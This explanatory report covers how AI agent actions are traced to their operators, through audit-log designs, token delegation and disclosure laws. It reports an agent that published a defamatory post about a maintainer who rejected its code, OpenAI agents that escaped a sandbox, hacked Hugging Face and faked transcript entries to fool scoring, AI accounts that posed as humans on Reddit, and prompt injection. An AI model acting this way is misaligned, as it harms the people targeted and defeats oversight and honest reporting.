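Suppose Asha sets up her month-long search for a cheaper room on 1 March and logs out, leaving the assistant and B's agent to carry on without her.

Under the token-exchange standard (Jones and colleagues), each exchange is a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the new token to the old one. If B's agent gets a seven-day token on 9 March and Asha withdraws her permission on 10 March, B's token may keep working until 16 March. During that time, the hotel's log will still show B's agent acting for Asha. The standard allows companies to pass on cancellations but doesn't require it.

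Tokens that last only a few minutes would shrink this gap, but something would have to keep renewing them for a month. OAuth has a "refresh token" for this, which works while the user is away. Each new token will name Asha as its subject, even if she hasn't logged in for three weeks. Her name in the log is evidence that she once gave permission, but not that she was present or that the permission was still in force.

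To establish what was in force, investigators need a history of the permission itself. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose a record for every change, which would state the old permission, the new one, what caused the change and who was responsible. Asha's might look like this:

| Date | Old permission | New permission | Cause |
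|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | None | Search | Asha sets up the search |
| 4 March | Search | Search, and book at up to €150 a night | Asha approves bookings |
| 10 March | Search, and book at up to €150 a night | None | Asha cancels |

If the assistant booked a room on 12 March, anyone who replayed these records could see that it no longer had permission. The design is meant for investigations after the fact, so a different mechanism would have to stop the booking.

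### When the logs have gaps

Even if every token is valid, investigators depend on what each party recorded. In the original dispute, Asha, A, B and the hotel each had a record of part of what happened, but no common reference number linked these records. To link them, Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that every request carry a trace identifier, which each participant copies into its own records, along with a pointer to the event that led to the request.

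| Event in the disputed booking | Who records it | What it points back to |
|---|---|---|
| Asha asks for two nights in Lisbon at no more than €150 | The app that Asha uses | Nothing, because the chain starts here |
| The assistant passes the price search to B's agent | Company A | Asha's request |
| B's agent returns rooms, dates and prices | Company B | The handover from A |
| The hotel receives a booking for the wrong weekend at €210 | The hotel | The assistant's decision to book |

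An investigator could compare these records to see whether the wrong dates first appeared in A's message to B, in B's results or in the final booking. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar case in which a user asks for a cheap flight and ends up with a business-class ticket that she can't cancel. Without linked records, she can't tell whether the mistake came from her own agent, the booking agency's or the airline's.

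They also want the hotel to record the request as it arrived, without relying on the assistant's account of what it sent. This matters because a company can edit its own log. A could, for example, change the dates in its records after Asha complains. One defence is to chain the entries together by including in each a hash, a short code computed from the whole of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then changes every code after it. But A could recompute all the later codes too, and nobody would notice unless someone outside A had kept a copy of one of the original codes.

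Kühlewind and Birkholz would therefore send the important records to a separate "transparency log", which nobody can rewrite unnoticed and which issues a signed receipt for each record. A then couldn't deny that a record existed or change what it contained. A could still submit a false record. To make that harder, the design allows for attestation, which is evidence from the computer of what software was running, and in what configuration, when it made the record. In August 2026, the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects, introduced TRACE, a standard for such evidence that includes attestation from the computer's hardware (Poireault, 2026, *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence*). Even if attestation showed that A was running its normal booking software, a bug in that software could still make the record false.

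Missing records are harder to deal with than altered ones. If the hotel's record points back to an event that A never recorded, investigators can see the gap and ask A about it. But if the hotel records nothing either, investigators may not be able to tell that anything is missing. Kühlewind and Birkholz accept that their design can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among all the parties. They also allow each agent's operator to keep the records itself, which is simpler but requires more trust in that operator.

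### The IETF's AUDIT session

Mirja Kühlewind, who works at the telecoms company Ericsson, has been trying to get the IETF to take up this work. In May 2026 she asked for a session to help set up a working group, as described in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026). The group would define common formats for audit records and a way to pass the identifiers from one service to the next, building on OAuth and the IETF's existing work on attestation and transparency logs. The IETF declined the request on 6 July.

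An AUDIT session took place at the November 2026 IETF meeting in San Francisco. It was a "birds of a feather" session, which the IETF uses to judge whether a problem is clear enough, and interests enough people, to justify a working group. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions. It set aside 15 minutes for three use cases (ordinary users, companies that rent cloud computers, and audits of audio and text) and 40 minutes for the proposed group's charter, followed by questions to the room about what to do next.

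A session like this can't adopt a standard, and as of early December the IETF doesn't seem to have announced whether it will create the group. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is still an individual draft. It will expire on 11 March 2027 unless they replace it, and the field names in its sample records are placeholders.

### Did Asha mean it?

Suppose the records are complete and unaltered, and they show that the assistant booked a non-refundable room at €140 a night, within Asha's limit and with a valid token. Asha still complains that the booking is for the wrong weekend.

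Asha may have typed the wrong dates. Or a page the assistant read may have contained hidden text saying that the hotel was full that weekend and to book the following one. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The token would be the same in both cases, with Asha as the subject and the assistant as the actor, because the attacker didn't need a credential. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* lists the alignment of the model behind the agent among the problems it doesn't solve.

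Investigators might find the hidden text if A had kept the page. But an agent can read hundreds of pages for one booking, and Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that records refer to an agent's tool results by their hash, partly to protect privacy. A hash can confirm that a saved copy is genuine, but investigators can't recover the page from it. Even if they had the page, they would have to show that the text changed what the assistant did. They could run the assistant again with and without the text, but language models don't always respond the same way twice, and A may have updated the model since. The assistant's explanation is poor evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its choice.

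Showing what Asha intended is just as hard. If the assistant asks her to approve forty things a day, she will probably stop reading them, and her signature will prove little more than that she tapped a button. Her answer to a rare request for confirmation, with the dates in large type, would be better evidence of what she wanted than a longer log of the agents' messages to each other.

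## How is the link to the operator lost or disguised, and what follows?

Everyone in the dispute over Asha's booking used a real name and would have replied if contacted. In other cases, the trail from an agent's action stops before it reaches an operator or leads to the wrong person. This can happen in at least six ways, and a single case can involve several of them.

| What goes wrong | Question left open | Who bears the cost | What can still be done |
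|---|---|---|---|
| An agent passes as an ordinary human | Is this a machine? | The counterparty, and honest people who come under suspicion | Act against the account, whoever or whatever runs it |
| Many agents share one credential | Which agent did it? | Everyone who relies on the other agents | Cancel the credential, which stops them all, and hold its owner responsible |
| One agent's work is spread over several providers | What was the agent doing overall? | The victim, who has to piece the story together | Get the providers to compare records, if necessary by court order |
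| An agent uses a stolen credential | Who answers for it? The record gives a wrong name | The credential's innocent owner | Cancel the credential and find out where the requests came from |
| The named operator is a front | Who was really in control? | The victim, and sometimes the front | Follow the payments |
| The operator has gone and the agent runs on | Who can stop it? | Whoever the agent deals with next | Ask the companies that host it or give it access to cut it off |

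An agent can pass as a human without anyone intending to deceive. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots, found no verified disclosure of what the agent was or whom it represented in 97.7% of the AI agent visits it judged legitimate. Someone who mistakes a hostile agent for a person may waste time looking for a personal enemy who doesn't exist.

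### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib as a volunteer. It is a free tool for drawing charts in Python, downloaded about 130 million times a month. Projects like this had been receiving a lot of poor code written with AI, so matplotlib's maintainers required every contribution to involve a human who understood it.

In February 2026 a GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. The task was labelled "Good first issue" (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh had written it up for beginners to practise on, which took him longer than making the change himself would have. The account's website identified it as an AI agent, MJ Rathbun, running on OpenClaw, the free software behind most of Moltbook's agents. Shambaugh closed the submission on 10 February.

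The agent responded with a blog post of about 1,100 words, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had gone through his past contributions and searched the web for personal information. In the post, the agent accused him of prejudice, insecurity and fear of competition, and presented invented details as fact. It later apologised, but the post stayed up and the agent kept submitting code to other projects.

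About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, usually where someone had linked to its post rather than his account of events. The maintainers later decided the change was too fragile to accept from anyone.

### The search for an owner

Shambaugh knew from the start that he was probably dealing with a machine, so he did not have to worry that an obsessive stranger might come to his house. But he had no idea who was operating it.

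PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reported that Shambaugh found several social media pages connected to the agent, including a Moltbook account. None of them led to a person. Moltbook required only an X account, which could belong to anybody, and OpenClaw runs on a home computer without registration. No company was running the agent, so he couldn't ask one to switch it off.

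Shambaugh asked the agent's owner to contact him, anonymously if they preferred. To rule out impostors, he asked anyone claiming the agent to send him a unique key and then post the same key from one of the agent's accounts. This would let the owner show that they controlled the agent without having to give their name.

A reader, Robert Lehmann, showed Shambaugh how to collect the agent's activity from GitHub. The data showed activity at regular intervals for 59 hours straight, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, with the attack coming eight hours in. A person couldn't work that steadily for 59 hours, so this is good evidence that software did most of the work. It is much weaker evidence that software acted alone in the attack, which took only an hour or two. Interviewed for *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution* (Weiss, 2026), Shambaugh accepted that somebody could have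 steered the agent for part of the time.

He also plotted the agent's activity by time of day, which can reveal when a person sleeps and so roughly where they live. But the agent was mostly replying to people, and he concluded that the pattern reflected when American users were online.

The agent's own statements did not identify its operator. In one comment it wrote that its operator had told it to stop arguing with maintainers, but it also gave its own name as the operator's. Shambaugh advised against reading much into this.

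### An anonymous admission

Six days after the attack, an anonymous statement from the operator appeared on the agent's blog. The operator described the agent as a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to scientific software. The agent ran on an isolated virtual machine and had its own accounts. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so no single company saw everything the agent was doing.

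According to the statement, the operator rarely sent the agent more than a few words, such as a question about what code it had fixed. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly, the operator only told it to act more professionally. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* also quotes the operator's conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize."

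Between two denials in the statement, the operator writes, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which taken literally is a confession. A "not" is probably missing, since the operator says elsewhere that the agent decided such things for itself. If the operator were named, a lawyer could clear this up with one question.

The operator also published the agent's SOUL.md, the file of plain-English instructions that gives an OpenClaw agent its personality. Under these instructions, the agent was a "scientific programming God" that should have strong opinions and shouldn't stand down when it was right. The file contained no instruction to attack anybody and none of the usual tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. But the agent could edit the file too, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing its ground and championing free speech had appeared. Shambaugh had asked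 for the file's earlier versions, which might have shown who wrote those lines, but the operator published only one version.

Shambaugh put odds on three explanations.

| What may have happened | His odds | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without instructions | 75% | It researched and wrote too fast for a person, and it later apologised and attacked nobody else | The operator could have sent it messages at any time |
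| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator left the agent running for six days and then came forward only anonymously | There was little reason to expect the story to spread, and the operator did eventually admit to running the agent |
| A human wrote the post and pretended to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done this before, and people were posing as agents on Moltbook | The account was active day and night, and its prose was quite unlike the operator's |

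These are one man's estimates, though he is generous to the operator for someone in his position. Outsiders could see the agent's actions on GitHub but not the messages it received, so the operator could have invented the whole account, including the file.

Whether the operator ordered the attack matters a good deal in deciding if they deserve punishment. Ordering it would have been deliberate harassment, while leaving an opinionated agent unsupervised was at worst careless. Shambaugh thinks the answer hardly matters to the public, because either anyone can now harass strangers easily or agents sometimes do it unprompted.

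Very little happened to the operator. Shambaugh asked for the agent to be shut down, and its GitHub account became inactive. He also asked GitHub to preserve the account as a public record. He had found clues to the operator's location and background but kept them to himself because he didn't want a witch hunt. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* lists the deployer as unknown.

A lawsuit might not have achieved more. Shambaugh told Weiss that he didn't consider the post libellous, because the false parts weren't seriously damaging. Three years earlier, researchers at HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, had asked in a proposal whether a bot can insult a human. The question felt rather hypothetical then, according to HIIG's *The bot that bit back* (2026).

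### How Hugging Face's attacker turned out to be OpenAI

The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 left far more evidence. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and some of the agents escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The two companies did not realise until 20 July that they were investigating the same events.

| Date in July | What happened |
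|---|---|
| 8–13 | The agents reach the internet and attack Hugging Face, mostly from the 11th |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 17 | OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asks whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to odd behaviour in its research systems |
| 20 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies compare evidence |
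| 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts that its models were responsible |

By 16 July, Hugging Face had used an AI model to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the attacker as an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company didn't know which model powered the system and named no suspect when it reported the attack to the police.

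OpenAI made the connection while investigating its own alert. It found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face also reported that its evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account.

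Hugging Face had held a clue to the operator all along, but a server's name alone proves little. Attackers often route traffic through other people's computers, so OpenAI could have been another victim.

This trace worked because OpenAI noticed the alert, kept the files, contacted Hugging Face and then admitted what it had found. An operator who wanted to stay hidden would not have contacted Hugging Face. Even so, OpenAI learned of the breach only about a week after the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

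The agents also left misleading evidence of who was responsible, apparently without trying to frame anybody. They broke in partly by using credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet. OpenAI (2026) says they also got into four accounts on four other services, using one to relay their traffic and another to store data. An investigator who relied only on a service's account records would have blamed an account holder whose only mistake was leaking a credential. The people whose keys Moltbook exposed faced the same risk.

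### Which of the 1,200 agents did what?

OpenAI both developed and operated these agents, so once it admitted responsibility, Hugging Face knew whom to hold accountable for all of them. Engineers trying to prevent a repeat also had to find out which agents started the attack, which ones joined in and why.

Login records couldn't show which agents took part in the attack, because OpenAI had given many of its agents the same credential for fetching software. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine other evidence. Two worked for METR, which evaluates AI models, and one for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents took part in the attack.

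To check whether they could match messages to agents, the researchers picked 100 messages at random and searched about 1,300 transcripts for the action that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Most activity could therefore be attributed to individual agents, but only with transcripts that OpenAI held and nobody else could have demanded quickly.

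Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and none gave times for individual actions, so the researchers had to reconstruct the times. At least 96 transcripts also contained false entries, because the agents had been experimenting with ways to make the record show one action while they carried out another. The agents were trying to fool the test's automated scoring rather than human investigators. The false entries the researchers found were small and obvious, but the researchers couldn't rule out more convincing ones.

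Wijk and colleagues couldn't read all the transcripts themselves, because many ran to millions of words or word fragments and the team had six days on site. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They caught the model making errors and tending to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

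Few victims could get an investigation like this, because it required an operator who had kept the transcripts, let outsiders in and supplied the computing power. If the 1,200 agents had belonged to 1,200 customers of one service and shared that service's credential, the missing detail would have mattered to Hugging Face too, because Hugging Face would have needed it to know whom to sue.

### Fronts, and agents with nobody behind them

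A front is a person or company that lends its name to an operator who wants to stay hidden. A platform's records can therefore be accurate and still list someone who has never seen the agent. A victim who sues the front may win a judgment against someone who has no money and who perhaps understood only that a stranger would pay to use their passport.

Payments usually reveal more than names in these cases, since somebody has to pay for models and computers. The tests in UNCITRAL's guide also help, because they are based on who controlled the system and who benefited from it. But the payments may run through another front, and each further step takes time and often requires another court order.

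People may also claim an agent that isn't theirs. Within two hours of MJ Rathbun's story spreading, someone had created a cryptocurrency named after the agent. That person was probably an opportunist with no connection to it. Shambaugh was wise to ask for proof of control before believing any confession, because money and attention were at stake.

An agent can end up with no operator at all, because software doesn't stop when the person who started it loses interest, dies or goes bankrupt. If an operator has paid 60 in advance for a server and a model that together cost 2 a day, the agent can run for 30 days with nobody watching. Shambaugh describes people who set up OpenClaw agents and come back a week later to see what the agents have done. For six days, outsiders couldn't tell whether MJ Rathbun's operator was keeping quiet or had forgotten about it.

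Operators who neglect their agents can still be liable. In a California case, an employer accused a former employee of taking trade secrets and obtained a temporary order barring him and his new company from using its information, or AI tools built with it. Their AI agents kept running, and in July 2026 a magistrate judge found that this broke the order, according to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026). The judge rejected the former employee's attempt to separate his own conduct from the agents' actions, but everyone in that case knew who the operators were.

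If nobody can find the operator, the victim may get the agent stopped but is unlikely to get compensation. The hosting company can shut down the computer the agent runs on, the model's provider can cancel its access, and platforms can close its accounts. If the agent runs an open-weight model on a home computer, there is no hosting company or model provider to cut it off, so each platform has to block it separately. A simple precaution is to make an agent's credentials expire unless a person renews them, so that an abandoned agent would lose its access within days or weeks even if nobody had noticed it.

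### What investigators can recover afterwards

Activity patterns are the easiest evidence to get because much of the activity is public. They can suggest that an account is automated, as MJ Rathbun's 59 hours of activity did, or that several accounts have one owner, as when four Moltbook accounts commented within seconds of each other. But they rarely reveal who the owner is. Companies have full access to their own logs, yet only 26% of the 300 business leaders in an Arkose survey were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

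Investigators usually need a provider's records to identify an operator. Shambaugh told Weiss that he would have had to subpoena GitHub for the operator's email address and then Google for information about that address, with perhaps more steps after that. Each provider can hand over only what it collected and kept. If there are three providers in a row, and each has an 80% chance of holding a useful record, the chance of reaching the operator is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. By the earlier formula for deterrence, that would be enough to discourage many solvent operators, but only if victims regularly pursued the records.

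US courts have an established procedure for identifying anonymous defendants. Mondaq's *Anonymous liars on the internet and what you can do about them* explains that in California, for example, the victim can sue a "John Doe", a placeholder for the unknown person, and ask for early access to evidence of that person's identity. Crowell & Moring's *Four Health Care Company v. John Doe Cases* describes a case in which a drug company got permission to demand that a health website hand over the names, contact details and internet addresses of anonymous critics.

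Judges often limit what the victim can learn. The legal blog Internet Cases reports that a court ordered three cryptocurrency exchanges, Coinbase, Binance and Gemini, to provide the unknown defendants' names, street addresses, phone numbers and email addresses. The court refused the plaintiff's request for a social security number and transaction logs because those went far beyond identification. The exchanges had to send the affected users a copy of the demand.

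It is hard to predict whether an attempt to identify anonymous people online will succeed. When a public relations firm tried to identify the people behind an alleged smear campaign, Meta and Pinterest objected that this would violate the right to anonymous speech, according to Midpage's *Jones v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025). Media Law Resource Center's *Digital Review* (2026) reports that the US Department of Homeland Security withdrew its demands for the identities of people who had posted videos of immigration agents, after critics objected that it was claiming too broad a power. But it also reports that a Maryland court refused to cancel a copyright subpoena to GoDaddy, which sells domain names.

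These hurdles protect people with good reasons to be anonymous. They also require a victim to have a plausible legal claim before a court will help trace the operator. By his own account, Shambaugh probably didn't have one, so he might not have obtained even the first subpoena. Someone who only wants a malfunctioning agent to stop may be in the same position.

### Could tracing after the fact be enough?

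Some of the evidence favours leaving things as they are. OpenAI and Hugging Face solved the worst case in July without any agent IDs, and courts can already unmask people who do serious harm. Arkose classified 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate, which suggests that most agents are harmless. Requiring all operators to identify themselves in advance would therefore mostly burden people who do no harm.

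Advance identification might not have helped Hugging Face much, since intruders have no reason to attach an honest ID. Requiring Hugging Face to turn away unidentified agents would have stopped the intruders only if Hugging Face had also detected agents logging in as ordinary users.

In both of the year's best-known cases, the operator came forward voluntarily. OpenAI reported its own agents, and MJ Rathbun's operator published a statement. We can't estimate from these cases how often investigators can find an operator who stays silent. A case is also more likely to become well known if somebody eventually explains it.

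Tracing afterwards is also too expensive for small harms. Suppose the hotel in Lisbon would have to spend €5,000 in legal fees to try to identify whoever booked the wrong weekend. With a 51% chance of identifying them and €420 at stake, it could expect to recover about €214, even if every operator it found paid in full, so it would write off the loss. An operator whose agents caused a thousand such losses could do €420,000 of damage without any one victim having a reason to go to court.

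Shambaugh thinks courts are also too slow to cope with people who each command many agents, since dealing with one offender takes a couple of years. Even finding the operator may not settle who pays. Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that the law on harm by agents still has essential gaps, especially over the liability of the companies that develop the models.

Shambaugh wants rules that would make agents identifiable, make their owners traceable and oblige platforms to enforce both. There is a strong case for doing at least some of this in advance, because subpoenas and forensic work depend on records that someone has already chosen to make. A requirement to record a working contact for each agent's operator and keep the logs for a year would make tracing easier without publishing anyone's name. It would do little against stolen credentials or a determined fraudster,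 but Shambaugh would have had someone to contact on the first day.

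## Must the other party be told that it is dealing with a machine, and whose?

Good logs help Asha and the hotel only after something has gone wrong. Before accepting a booking, the hotel may want to know whether it is dealing with a machine and who is accountable for that machine. An agent can disclose either fact without disclosing the other.

| | Counterparty knows the operator | Counterparty doesn't know the operator |
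|---|---|---|
| **Agent discloses that it is a machine** | An approved Wikipedia bot, whose page identifies its operator's account | MJ Rathbun, whose website called it an AI agent |
| **Agent hides that it is a machine** | Perplexity's shopping assistant on Amazon | The AI accounts that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit |

Scott Shambaugh didn't have to fear an obsessive stranger, because MJ Rathbun was open about being a machine, but he had nobody to complain to because he didn't know whose it was. Amazon knew which customer's account the assistant used and which company supplied the assistant, but it couldn't apply its rules about software because it couldn't tell which clicks came from software. The people on Reddit didn't know that they were dealing with a machine or whose it was, and they argued with characters that a language model had made up.

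Knowing that the other party is a machine changes how people act during the conversation, such as how much they confide and whether they double-check a claim. The operator's name matters mostly when someone has a complaint or money to collect.

### When only the platform knows the operator

Suppose the travel site labels Asha's review "posted by an AI agent" but does not publish her name. Readers can discount the review if they distrust machines. If the hotel thinks the review is false, it can complain to the site, which can take the review down and warn Asha. The hotel doesn't need her name as long as the site answers complaints, keeps its records and can fix the problem itself.

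Prepaid bookings are similar, because once the hotel has the money, it has little reason to care who is behind the agent. But if an agent reserves forty rooms for a wedding, with payment due on arrival, the hotel needs to know at the time of booking who will owe the money if nobody comes. It also needs to know who is behind the agent if the harm is too large for the platform to repair, as when a false review costs the hotel a season's revenue.

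### What Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50(1) of the AI Act requires the provider of an AI system that interacts directly with people to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The provider is whoever develops the system and puts it on the market under its own name. If company A developed the assistant, the duty falls on A, not Asha.

The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) confirms that it took effect on time, although the EU postponed some of the Act's other rules in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The only delay to the transparency rules gave systems already on the market until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated content.

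The Act has no separate legal category for agents, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out, so an agent has to meet the same conditions as any other AI system. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists four:

1. The software counts as an AI system under the Act.
2. Its provider designed it for a real two-way exchange, and not just to collect data or send automated replies.
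3. It communicates with the person directly, without a human in between.
4. The other party is a human being, whether a consumer or somebody at work.

If the assistant fills in a form on the hotel's website and software processes it, A owes no disclosure, because the Commission excludes communication between machines. But if the assistant emails the reception desk about a late arrival and a clerk writes back, A does owe disclosure. The same booking can involve both kinds of contact, and A might not know in advance which to expect. Gleiss Lutz's *Update on AI transparency in advertising* reports that under the Commission's guidelines, a provider that can't reliably rule out contact with a person should build disclosure into the agent from the start.

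Providers needn't disclose that a system is AI when this is already obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives programming assistants and an animated character in a single-player game as likely examples, but excludes a robotic pet that closely resembles an animal. The Commission wants this exception read narrowly, and the rule probably still protects the clerk in Lisbon, because a fluent email signed "Asha's assistant" could easily come from a human. Gleiss Lutz notes that the guidelines treat the word "assistant" as too ambiguous to count as disclosure. Purely machine-readable marks don't count either, so a signed web request would not be enough for the clerk.

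### Does the agent also have to say whose it is?

Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are dealing with AI. According to Gleiss Lutz, the Commission's guidelines also require an agent that interacts with people to disclose the person on whose behalf it is acting.

This addition is significant, but its legal force is limited. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that the guidelines are non-binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the article means. When the European Commission approved the text on 20 July, it said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in every official language (*Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, 2026). By early November, the Commission's website described the guidelines as adopted and offered them in every official language except Romanian.

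The person on whose behalf the assistant acts is presumably Asha, whose name is useful if the hotel wants somebody to pay for the room. If the assistant malfunctions and sends the same email every few seconds, the hotel would rather have A's name. The disclosure doesn't prove that the name is right, since the agent only states it. TomWikiAssist also gave Wikipedia's editors a name, which they had no way to verify.

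A provider that ignores Article 50 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. National authorities do most of the enforcement. They can fine a company like A, but if nobody can identify the provider, fining it is as difficult as suing it.

### California and the other states

California's bot law, in force since 2019, is much narrower. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, makes it unlawful to use a bot online to mislead somebody in California about its artificial identity in order to deceive them about the content of the communication and thereby promote a sale or influence a vote. A person who discloses that they are using a bot isn't liable, and doesn't have to say whose bot it is.

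Proving a violation means showing what the bot's user intended, which DLA Piper (2026) noted may often be hard in a January comparison of state laws. The law would not have covered MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh even if the agent had posed as a human, because the agent wasn't selling anything or seeking votes. A bill to widen the law, AB 410, stalled in committee in August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025).

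A California State Assembly analysis of AB 410 describes an older rule for recorded phone messages. Before the recording plays, a live human voice must state the nature of the call and the name, address and telephone number of any business represented, and the person called must have a chance to refuse the message. California therefore requires more identification for a recorded phone message than for an AI agent that negotiates by email.

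In September 2026 California passed another law, AB 1609, on customer service chatbots; GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026) reproduces the text. Businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue may not present such a chatbot as human, and must disclose what it is if a reasonable person would probably be misled. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but customers can't sue under the law. It protects only individuals who live in California, and it exempts communication lines that a business keeps for dealing with other businesses. It appears to take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws passed in 2026.

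Other states require disclosure under different conditions. Wiley Connect's *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* explains that Maine requires it whenever a reasonable consumer could take a chatbot for a person. Utah usually requires a business to disclose only if a consumer clearly asks, but in regulated occupations, high-risk conversations, such as those involving health or legal services, require disclosure even if the consumer doesn't ask.

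Most of the recent activity concerns "companion" chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts twelve states with such laws. New York's law requires a notice at the start of a conversation, though it need not appear more than once a day, and a reminder every three hours if the conversation continues. These laws would rarely apply to a booking agent, because it isn't a companion.

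| Law | When the duty applies | Must the agent's operator be named? | Does it protect businesses? | Does it cover dealings between agents? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | An AI system interacts directly with a person, unless that is obvious | Not in the article; under the guidelines, an agent names whoever it acts for | Yes, if an employee deals with the agent | No |
| California's bot law | Somebody uses a bot to mislead a person about a sale or a vote | No | Possibly, since the text is not limited to consumers | Probably not |
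| California's AB 1609 | A large business's chatbot could pass for human | No | No | No |
| Maine | A consumer could take a chatbot for a person | No | No | No |
| Utah | A consumer asks, or the conversation is high-risk | No | No | No |

State legislators mostly had in mind a company's chatbot talking to the company's own customers. Those customers already know whose website they are on, so there is little need to name the operator. An agent like Asha's works for the customer instead. These laws would require a large hotel chain to tell Asha that its chatbot is a machine, but they would rarely require her assistant to tell the hotel that it is one.

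### What agents disclose in practice

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. For most, the researchers found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were AI. At least six used browser descriptions and internet addresses that made them look like people browsing. An agent may disclose more than its developer has documented, so the index is better evidence of what companies commit to than of how their agents behave.

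Whether an agent discloses that it is an AI can also depend on the role its operator gives it. In *Self-Transparency Failures in Expert-Persona LLMs* (2025), Alex Diep told sixteen open-weight models to act as professionals, such as a neurosurgeon or a financial adviser, and then asked increasingly pointed questions about where their expertise came from. At the first question, models acting as the financial adviser disclosed that they were AI in nearly a third of trials, compared with fewer than 4% for the neurosurgeon. Over all 19,200 trials, the disclosure rate ranged from about 3% to about 74%, depending on the model, and larger models weren't reliably more likely to disclose.

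Diep's questions were indirect, so a model that stayed in character might still have answered truthfully if he had asked directly whether it was human. Some developers set rules for that case, including Anthropic, whose published principles forbid Claude to deny being an AI to anyone who sincerely asks. But a counterparty who suspects nothing won't ask, and an operator with an open-weight model can train it to ignore such a rule.

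### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

People on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. In April 2025 the forum's moderators announced that University of Zurich researchers had been testing AI on members without telling them. Over about four months, the researchers' accounts had posted more than 1,700 comments written by language models, without disclosing this as the forum's rules required.

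The accounts also made up personal histories. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, another a trauma counsellor, and another a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

The researchers compared three ways of writing a comment. The first gave the model only the post it was answering. The second also gave it the author's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model from the author's earlier posts. The third used a model trained on comments that had previously changed somebody's mind on the forum. The researchers measured success by the "delta", a mark that authors award to a comment that changes their view.

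*Can AI Change Your View?*, a 2025 draft, reported success rates of 17% for the basic comments, 18% for the personalised ones and 9% for those from the trained model. The baseline for human commenters was about 3%. The draft also said that no forum member had raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

These figures don't measure how much hiding the AI's involvement helped it persuade people, because no comments were labelled as AI-written for comparison. The invented personal histories may also have made the comments more persuasive, since people are more likely to defer to someone who says he has lived through the thing under discussion. The human baseline came from the forum's ordinary users, who weren't part of a randomised comparison. The experiment does show that AI accounts can take part in thousands of people's conversations for months without the participants objecting.

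Forum members learned of the experiment because the researchers told the moderators afterwards. The moderators kept the researchers' names private but named the university, and knowing the university was enough for the moderators to complain to it. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish. Someone running the same accounts to sell a product or sway an election would have had no reason to tell the moderators.

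### What happens when people are told

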